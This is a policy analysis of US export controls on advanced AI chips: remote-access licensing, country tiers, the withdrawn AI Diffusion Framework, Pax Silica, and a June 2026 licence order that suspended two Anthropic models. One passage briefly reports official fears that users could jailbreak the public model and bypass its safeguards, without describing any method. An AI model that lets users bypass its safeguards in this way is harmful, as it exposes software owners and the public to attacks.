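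BIS said in opinions issued in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends in work and receives results, but the provider ships no chip, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, buying far more than the size of their economies would suggest, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. The Chilean company could apparently have rented out all 2,000 of its chips in the same way.

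### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS accepts public comments, which are due by mid-January 2027. BIS's press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual phrase as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

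The rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for "super intelligence", which replaces "artificial intelligence" in recent American documents under Executive Order 14434. The new term describes the same chips, with the same classification numbers, that earlier rules called AI or advanced computing chips, so the rule is not limited to machines more capable than people.

Under a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of compute to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also includes Cambodia, Iraq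 and Lebanon, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A large amount means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and it takes about 750 H100s to reach the limit. TechCrunch calculated this figure, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more than twice the TPP, so fewer than 400 of them reach the limit.

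The threshold is low, since leading developers train their models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence. BIS never enforced the rule, a three-tier scheme, and has now formally withdrawn it.

BIS counts only the compute in a data centre that restricted companies can use. The Chilean company's 2,000 chips come to 32 million TPP, but it could rent 700 of them, or 11.2 million TPP, to a Chinese customer and stay below the threshold. If the customer also rented 100 chips at the company's second site, the two rentals would come to 12.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. BIS would count them together if the sites were "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a single pool, even if the connection is only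 digital.

Indirect access also counts, so if the Chilean company rents its chips to an Argentine firm that trains a model for a Chinese firm, the Chinese firm is a user for this purpose. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods with a small share of American content, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that nobody with reason to know of the restricted use may rely on that exemption here.

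The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. Suppose the supplier lawfully delivers the servers in January, when the company has no Chinese customers, and the company signs a large one in June. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the company now needs an American licence although the chips have not moved. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives a similar example. According to WilmerHale, an operator needs the licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, and American-run data centres are not exempt.

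The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and on social media. It does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software. Suppliers must report arrangements under the exception to BIS.

Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply only to these existing arrangements, though Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* applies them to the whole rule. WilmerHale could not find in the rule's text which prohibition such a licence would lift. For chips already delivered, BIS's practical threat seems to be to block the next shipment or to put the operator on the Entity List. An operator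 that plans to buy more American chips therefore has more to lose by not complying than one that already has all the chips it needs.

### Two disputes over the rule's legal basis

BIS also says that many of the old rental arrangements were already illegal. According to the preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, the phrase "for an entity" has covered remote users since 2023 whenever a restricted company was the buyer or took more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS urges companies that broke this rule to report themselves. It has an argument, because a chip can be "for" a company that never receives it. But BIS had told the industry twice that renting out compute was not an export, and it did not clearly say otherwise in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. A foreign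 operator that relied on published American guidance could now have to report itself for a violation.

The other dispute is over whether Congress gave BIS this power. The Export Control Reform Act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts that it covers a foreign company renting out computing power. BIS had supported a bill to authorise controls on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. BIS can answer that it is regulating the chip by attaching a condition to its use, as end-use controls always have. That answer is stronger for new shipments than for chips delivered years ago. A foreign operator that wants to test the point in court would have to sue the government that decides whether it can buy more chips, and the Export Control Reform Act excludes most ordinary judicial review of BIS's decisions.

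### Suppliers as enforcers

BIS has had only a dozen or so officers stationed abroad in recent years, far too few to inspect the world's data centres, so it relies on suppliers to check their customers and gives them a strong reason to do so. A supplier breaks the rule if it ships without a licence and has "knowledge" of a restricted use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, which officials can infer if the supplier deliberately avoids the facts. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

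Under the November rule, the supplier must obtain, and be able to produce, information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier may be able to rebut this presumption, since National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the missing information as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Few suppliers are likely to risk relying on a rebuttal for an ordinary order.

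To buy its chips, the Chilean company must therefore tell a foreign supplier who owns its customers, even if Chilean law does not require it. It may also need to learn who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to that information. Law firms sell advice on such rules and have some interest in making them sound demanding, but their reading of the customer checks closely follows the rule's wording.

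Suppliers must also tell recipients about the rule. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that a notice must now accompany every shipment of advanced chips made without a licence. The notice states that the recipient must get BIS's permission before supplying more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, and must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. Anyone who later passes on the chips without a licence must give the same notice to the next recipient. If the Chilean company sells its servers to a university, it must inform the university of an American rule that the Chilean legislature has never considered.

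Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese access before the rule appeared. Earlier in November it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reported, though it was unclear how well this worked. Since the figure is close to BIS's threshold of half a data centre's compute, Nvidia probably based it on that. The new rule is much stricter for large sites. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have met Nvidia's condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, but can now rent them only about 750 without a licence.

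BIS also enforces its controls through chip factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foreign firms that make and package chips for other designers to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. According to Holland & Knight, designers based outside Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries cannot qualify as "authorized", which excludes Israeli designers. An Israeli designer without separate approval therefore faces immediate disruption at a Taiwanese factory, although Israel is a founder of Pax Silica.

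### Which countries need a licence

A supplier can send the Chilean company's 2,000 chips without a licence if its checks find no restricted buyer or use. If the same company built its data centre in Brazil, the supplier would need a licence no matter who the customers were. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the November rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

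Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth addition beside the five, but BIS's summary does not. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) resolves the difference by explaining that shipments to the Emirates need a licence only where a separate American rule of July 2026 would require one, and that BIS presumes it will approve the applications. Hawkins's *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (2026) reports that the earlier rule loosened the controls and opened a way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence. The Emirates therefore have much better terms than the five named countries.

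The table lists the main categories, based on A&O Shearman and The Legal 500. Groups D:1 and D:4 are older EAR lists of countries that raise security or missile concerns, and have long included Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

| Destination | When advanced chips need a licence | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Always | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some less powerful chips going to China and Macau |
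| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Always, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
| Most countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 | Always | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Only where the July 2026 rule would require it | Presumption of approval |
| Most others, including Chile | Only for a restricted buyer or use | Case by case for data centres serving restricted companies |

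How strictly the rules treat each country is odd in places. Applications for Saudi Arabia start with a presumption of approval, unlike those for Singapore. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. A Brazilian hospital that wants the same chip now faces the same type of review, though the conditions for Chinese buyers are stricter.

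The exemption for American-headquartered recipients could change who owns the data centres in the five countries. Under this part of the rule, Amazon can bring chips into Brazil without a licence as long as its suppliers send BIS monthly reports, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. If this leads Brazilian users to rent from Amazon, the United States could more easily cut off Brazil's access to computing. The advantage for American companies may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about restricting the data centres they run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

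### From the buyer to its government

A company in one of the five countries may do everything BIS asks and still not get a licence. According to The Legal 500, BIS also considers how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate with BIS on enforcement. Two identical companies, one in Thailand and one in Indonesia, could therefore get different decisions. A company that is refused a licence has a reason to lobby for the laws that BIS wants, and its government can improve companies' chances by passing them.

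BIS also says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. It adds that foreign persons involved in evasion may be placed on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. The Commerce Secretary can put more countries on the licence list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chile does not currently face a licence requirement, but it could if its officials ignore smuggling.

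In terms of the compliance formula, a government that adopts matching controls faces a lower chance of a cut-off than one that does nothing, but how much lower is hard to judge. BIS's summary does not define tolerating evasion. It describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", while the explanation that follows calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a different standard. A government therefore cannot easily tell which law would be enough to get its companies better treatment. This uncertainty may lead a cautious government to do more than BIS would have required, or convince a sceptical one that the effort is pointless.

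Signing the San Francisco Declaration did not exempt Singapore from the rule. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, signed on the day BIS announced that chips sent there would need a licence. The United Arab Emirates also signed, but its better terms come from a separate American regulation.

Governments have had little time to respond to the rule that took effect on 19 November. The week before BIS published it, Malaysia announced that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use. That announcement cannot have been a response to the rule, though the Malaysian government may have expected a similar one.

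### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

American officials have now controlled more than chips in this way. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against uses such as finding flaws in software, while Mythos 5 was for a selected group of organisations and had some of these safeguards lifted.

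At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Officials were concerned that users could jailbreak Fable 5, bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

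The letter covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It could reach people inside the country because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Americans therefore lost access too, as did users in Britain and Japan, although both governments had signed the Pax Silica Declaration and its promise on access.

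The measure was legally an "is informed" letter, by which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular items, though reports called it a directive, an order or a rule. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and a Harvard Law Review blog essay identifies it as a licence requirement of this kind under Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use controls. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office gives the exact provision as § 744.22(b), though it cites the wrong title of the federal regulations. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says the letter also invoked the part of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies. These accounts are compatible because the regulation sets out the procedure for using powers granted by the Act.

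The choice of regulation was strange, since § 744.22 mainly concerns foreign military intelligence services, and the letter applied equally to a Canadian student. Very few people made the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to its customers the next day, but restored Mythos 5 only to a vetted group of American organisations. Foreign organisations did not regain the more powerful model when the legal restriction ended, because Anthropic still decided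 who could use it.

Anthropic had to make commitments in return. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Lutnick's letter recorded a pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and an agreement to work with the government on standards for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. This suggests that officials can limit foreign access to a model without a formal letter.

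BIS withdrew the letter before any court had to decide whether using a model from abroad is an export. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it. A person who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model. The government's best reply is that an answer can itself contain controlled technology, such as instructions for attacking a network. That would justify controls on some answers, but it makes barring all foreigners from using the model much harder to justify.

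The November rule deleted the EAR's classification for model weights, which had been part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS can still send any developer a letter like the one it sent in June. Countries that depend on rented American models therefore cannot look up the rule that might cut them off, and the June letter gave them no time to prepare. Data centres with Chinese customers, by contrast, have 90 days to apply for a licence, and their chips keep working in the meantime.

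## Trusted partners and countries under enhanced scrutiny

BIS treats chip orders from Chile, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates differently, so in practice it already ranks countries. A tier list makes such a ranking explicit. The exporting state assigns every country to a tier, and each tier has its own terms of sale. Countries in the top tier buy freely or nearly so. Those in the middle need case-by-case approval, face extra checks or may import only a fixed quantity, and those at the bottom usually get nothing. Similar systems existed before AI, including Cold War licensing benefits and the grey lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

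"Trusted partner" and "enhanced scrutiny" are generic labels for the top and middle tiers. No adopted text seems to use both as tier names. The Pax Silica Declaration uses only "trusted partner" and does not define it.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assigns countries to tiers, usually after consulting other departments. A company that is refused a licence can appeal to the head of BIS, but a government cannot use that procedure to challenge its country's tier, because tiers are set by regulation and the procedure does not cover regulations. A foreign government can only submit a comment, as any member of the public can, or raise the matter with the US government.

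### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the fullest tier list for AI so far. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement country by country. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the framework.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could buy almost without restriction. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS's default was to refuse sales to them. The middle tier contained all other countries, including Poland, Israel and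 Yemen.

A company's nationality counted as well as its location. A data centre in France with a Brazilian parent company was not a top-tier customer.

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) quotes the official reason for the top tier: its governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". In the firm's reading, the middle-tier countries had in common only that Washington thought their controls on chips and computing power fell short. Barath Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reaches a similar conclusion. NATO membership was evidently not enough, since Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states all missed the top tier. BIS published no score or checklist from which a government such as Poland's could have learned what it lacked.

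Buyers in the middle tier had several ways to get chips. The table converts the limits into H100s, at roughly 16,000 TPP each.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | Notice to BIS |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | BIS presumes approval until the country reaches its cap |
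| Ordinary licence after a government agreement | Up to double | 100,000 | The government aligns its policies with American ones |
| Approved national operator | 633 million, rising to just over 5 billion by 2027, per company and country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Security checks and distance from China |
| Approved operator from a top-tier country | 7% of the company's worldwide compute in any one middle-tier country | Varies | Security checks, and most of its compute stays in top-tier countries |

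### India's place in the middle tier

According to CSIS, India planned about 3 gigawatts of data centres when BIS published the framework. Reliance Industries had announced a campus of that size at Jamnagar, mainly for AI. The framework would have affected Indian buyers very differently depending on what they wanted to buy.

A university that wanted 1,000 H100s could have bought them without a licence under the exemption for small orders. These orders did not count towards the national cap, and BIS did not limit how many organisations could use the exemption. Thirty organisations buying the maximum would have brought about 51,000 H100s into India in one year, more than the cap allowed through ordinary licences in three years.

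A company that wanted 10,000 chips needed a licence, and five orders of that size would have used up India's allocation almost exactly. Applications were handled first come, first served, so a sixth company would have faced a presumption of refusal until after 2027, however trustworthy it was.

CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 70 megawatts, a little over 2% of the planned Jamnagar campus's capacity. CSIS also stresses that the allowance would shrink as chips improved, from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s or 13,000 GB300s. These chip counts are right but could mislead, because the cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), and 13,000 GB300s have the same total as 50,000 H100s. India's difficulty would have been that its cap stayed fixed until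 the end of 2027 while American clusters kept growing.

The Indian government could have doubled the cap by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that such arrangements would align a country's efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. At the CSIS price, India would have gained the right to buy another $1.25 billion of hardware. A government can weigh that sum against the drawbacks of rewriting its export law. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the later American rules offer outsiders such a definite exchange.

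An Indian company could obtain even more chips as a "National Validated End User", an operator that BIS had cleared in advance to receive them for its data centres. These chips did not count towards India's cap. Three approved companies, each at the 2027 limit, could have installed 960,000 H100s in India, about 19 times the cap on ordinary licences. The compute India could have had therefore depended more on how many companies BIS approved than on the widely reported cap of 50,000 chips per country.

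To be approved, applicants had to meet detailed requirements on physical security, staff, suppliers and record-keeping, and in many cases give up ties to China. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) points out that they would also have had to comply with American rules on outbound investment and technology supply chains that might not otherwise apply to them, and describes this as voluntarily accepting American jurisdiction in exchange for access. In the firm's example, a Mumbai company that wants to run data centres in Kenya and Israel would have needed a separate authorisation for each country, whereas an approved British company could have used a single status almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries.

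The company's government mattered too. Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected that no operator could benefit until the country hosting the data centre had reached an arrangement with Washington, and the terms of that arrangement were still undefined. CSIS describes government assurances as "strongly encouraged". On either reading, a company that met every technical condition might still have had to persuade New Delhi to make promises to the United States.

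American cloud companies had an easier route into India. They had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries, and could put up to 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s worldwide could have installed 140,000 in India, nearly three times the national cap. CSIS expected local operators across the middle tier to end up leasing their buildings to such companies, because their construction loans would fall due whether or not BIS had approved their chips. Indians would have had plenty of compute but would have rented much of it from American companies.

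Some middle-tier countries stood to gain. BIS already required a licence for every advanced chip going to much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and the small-order exemption would have removed that requirement for most buyers there.

### Why Washington withdrew the framework

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally rescinded it in a November 2026 rule, so India's caps never applied.

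BIS gave both domestic and diplomatic reasons for reversing course on the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and bad for American innovation. BIS also cited the diplomatic harm of relegating partners to "second-tier" status (Swanson, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Sydney-based United States Studies Centre, gives Portugal and Austria as examples of NATO allies that the framework had offended, although Austria is not in NATO.

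American companies' objections probably mattered more. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all opposed the rule, and seven Republican senators warned the commerce secretary that it would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Middle-tier governments had no vote on the framework and no right of appeal, but firms that wanted to sell to them had influence in Washington. That influence protects buyers only while their interests match the seller's, and an American cloud company may be happy with a rule that restricts its Brazilian competitor.

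There was a serious case for the framework. Gulf states with cheap energy and large state funds could have attracted the training of frontier models away from the United States, to places where Washington had less control over security. The framework also set numerical limits, so countries knew how much they could buy. Harithas recognized the strategic problem but thought the remedy would defeat itself, because countries that Washington deliberately kept a generation behind would look for other suppliers and build on Chinese open models. He accepted that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term. BIS never enforced the caps, so there was no test of whether they would drive customers away or provide the intended protection.

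Harithas also predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the framework. He was wrong about that, but the concerns behind it returned. He had ranked Malaysia as the country the framework would hurt most and India second, and had named Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil among the others it would hurt. In November 2026, BIS put Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand under a licence requirement, but not India.

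Before that, the Commerce Department had drafted a much wider rule, which it withdrew in March 2026. According to press reports, the draft would have required American permission for chip exports to almost every country, with lighter checks for small installations. For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering asking for security guarantees or investment in American AI infrastructure. The draft resembled one of the replacements that the United States Studies Centre had thought possible, a strict worldwide rule from which countries could negotiate exemptions. It would have let countries earn better treatment through investment as well as good controls. The withdrawal spared most countries a new licence requirement, but it also left them without any published account of how to earn better treatment.

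### How the Emirates moved up

BIS now promotes countries one at a time, and the United Arab Emirates is the best recent example. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved it from two groups of countries that raise security concerns to Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists of NATO countries and other allies. MacTech's *Apple and other companies will have easier access to certain UAE computing* (2026), summarising Reuters, notes that the Emirates became the only country in A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods.

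The United Arab Emirates therefore cannot have earned its place in the usual way. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department gave several reasons. The Emirates had worked with the United States against Iran for decades, played "a key role" during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and had investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. BIS also mentioned an Emirati commitment to prevent the diversion of technology. Other governments could make the same commitment, but they could hardly match the other reasons.

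Despite promoting the UAE, BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and lifted it only for approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists these as Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. G42 and Core42 have approval for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027 according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. By then they must either have become "U.S. companies" or have obtained a new approval.

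Any other Emirati company must ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether it may join the list. BIS promises to review requests within 30 days, case by case, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "newly-established, but undefined". Lawyers also found that the rule's introduction frees approved recipients from licences for all advanced chips, while the amended regulation does so only for the less powerful category. A company buying the more powerful chips has to rely on BIS's statement that it will not enforce the remaining licence requirement.

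The Emirates is now formally in the same group as Britain and Japan. But a private Emirati company without approval is treated much more like one from a country under enhanced scrutiny, although BIS presumes that it will grant the company's licences.

### Relief for countries that copy the rule

Under an equivalence exemption, the United States also drops a licence requirement for countries that adopt matching controls in their own law, as it did for chipmaking machines in December 2024.

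The largest example concerns Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made goods going to Russia, and later did the same for Belarus. It excused countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls of their own. The official list, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has 38 entries. The 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were on it by 3 March. South Korea was added a week later, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland were added in April, and Taiwan was added in February 2023. The same countries are exempt from certain American licence requirements on Iran.

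South Korea's case comes close to meeting the test for an effectively binding rule. BIS left the country off its first list of exempt countries, which meant that Korean manufacturers might need American licences to sell Korean-made goods to Russia. After Korean officials went to Washington, Seoul agreed to control a further set of goods in line with the American rule, largely to keep its companies out of the American licensing system. It is unclear whether Seoul would have done this anyway, since it had already said it would join the international sanctions. Washington's list probably affected the timing and detail of the Korean controls more than the decision to adopt them.

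A country gains nothing under this system by adopting only part of the American position. Singapore, unusually for a Southeast Asian state, imposed its own controls on Russia in March 2022, covering military goods and several categories of electronics, but it is not on the list.

The Russian list also shows how little the AI Diffusion Framework relied on a country's general record. It includes all 18 top-tier partners, but also 20 countries that missed the top tier, among them Poland, Portugal, Estonia and Switzerland. The United States had judged these 20 countries' controls good enough for Russia, where American interests were immediate, but three years later it did not accept them as equals on AI chips, so cooperating on one set of controls did not ensure favorable treatment under another.

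In September 2024 BIS created a narrower exception, License Exception Implemented Export Controls. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* added controls on certain quantum computing, semiconductor and 3D-printing technologies and exempted trade with countries that had "implemented equivalent technical controls". The notice *New BIS License Type C70* names Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom as eligible. Eligibility depends on the item. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists Italy and the United Kingdom as eligible for one category of equipment from 27 August 2024 and Finland from 17 September.

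This exemption is the most transparent of the American arrangements. A government can see which item is controlled, pass its own law on that item, and check a table for its country's name. But BIS still decides whether the foreign law is equivalent, and a country can benefit only if it can write and enforce technical controls, which is hard for small states without a licensing office.

The United States does not exempt countries with equivalent export controls from its licensing rules for advanced AI chips, so Singaporean companies would still need American licences even if Singapore copied the American chip rules word for word.

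As introduced in 2026, the MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on sales of chipmaking machines to China. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to the machines their companies make. The Netherlands and Japan would have to choose between writing the restrictions themselves and having their firms follow American ones. The bill has not become law.

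This takes the same form as the exemption BIS gave in its 2022 Russia controls. But most of the governments exempted then wanted to punish Russia anyway, so the exemption mainly spared their companies from having to follow two sets of rules. The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, so if it tightened its law within the deadline, the change would be hard to explain except by the threat. The Netherlands has more bargaining power than most countries because American chipmakers need ASML's machines.

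### Plans for a shared list

Some governments would like to sort countries jointly. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" plan at their June 2026 summit in Evian, in the same month that Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models and then restored it in stages. The plan has not replaced national lists. BIS promoted the Emirates in July and demoted five other countries in November, both through US legal action alone. A G7 list might do little for countries in the middle, because all seven G7 members were in the framework's top tier, and the states deciding whom to trust would be ones that Washington already trusted.

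Pax Silica offers its members a faster shipping lane called Pax Pass. The lane does much less for companies that need a licence than for those whose goods can already move freely, because the wait for BIS comes before the shipment. The United States Studies Centre found that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023.

### What Pax Silica signatories get

If signing the Pax Silica Declaration brought a country into a trusted tier, signatories should have easier access to chips than comparable countries that did not sign. The table compares twelve signatories, including every founder except the United States, with Taiwan, which has not signed. It also includes the Russian list as a separate measure of whether Washington accepts a country's controls as equivalent.

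| Place | Tier in the 2025 framework | Licence for advanced chips because of destination, late 2026 | Excused from US licences on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom (founders) | Top | No | Yes |
| Italy, Netherlands, Norway | Top | No | Yes |
| Israel (founder) | Middle | No, but its chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" | No |
| Singapore (founder) | Middle | Yes, except for companies with American headquarters | No |
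| India | Middle | No | No |
| Qatar | Middle | Yes, with a presumption of approval | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle | Yes, except for approved recipients | No |
| Taiwan (has not signed) | Top | No | Yes |

The seven Pax Silica signatories that were in the top tier in January 2025, eleven months before the group existed, now face none of these restrictions. Of the five signatories from the middle tier, only India also faces none, and it needed no licence before it signed. Singapore needs a licence for American chips even though it helped to found the group, while Taiwan did not sign the declaration and does not need one.

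Data centres in Israel can import Nvidia chips without a licence, so the restriction on Israeli chip designers is easy to miss. Holland & Knight pointed out that the November rule causes these designers trouble with Taiwanese factories. Since Israel's strength is in design, this could matter more to it than a limit on imports.

The public record gives no sign that joining Pax Silica was enough to raise a country's classification. The Emirates rose after signing, but the Commerce Department's stated reasons were about Iran, trade and investment. Qatar, another Gulf monarchy with large investments in the United States, signed in the same year, and its classification did not change. Membership may still have helped in private.

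Members might be more likely to face closer scrutiny. Washington has most to gain from signing up countries that many chips pass through, and those are also the countries where it worries most about smuggling. Singapore is on both lists, possibly for this reason. If so, the table cannot show that the declaration is worthless to Singapore, which might have faced worse terms without it. The table does show that a government that signed in the hope of licence-free chips had not received them a year after the launch.

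## Government purchasing and export finance

Governments can also influence other countries as customers and lenders. The United States bars its agencies from buying certain products, and its contractors extend the ban to subcontractors abroad through flow-down clauses, which are contract terms that a contractor must copy into its subcontracts. The US government also helps foreign buyers pay for American AI systems, on conditions that limit who may supply the parts. Because both methods work through contracts, they can affect a country that has signed no declaration and needs no licence for its chips.

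### Section 889, clause by clause

Congress set the pattern in August 2018, in section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The section names the Chinese telephone network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the radio maker Hytera. It also covers their affiliates, and the defense secretary can add suppliers that he or she reasonably believes are connected to the Chinese government.

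| Provision | Effect | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1)(A), "Part A" | Agencies may not buy anything that has the named companies' equipment as a substantial or essential component | August 2019 |
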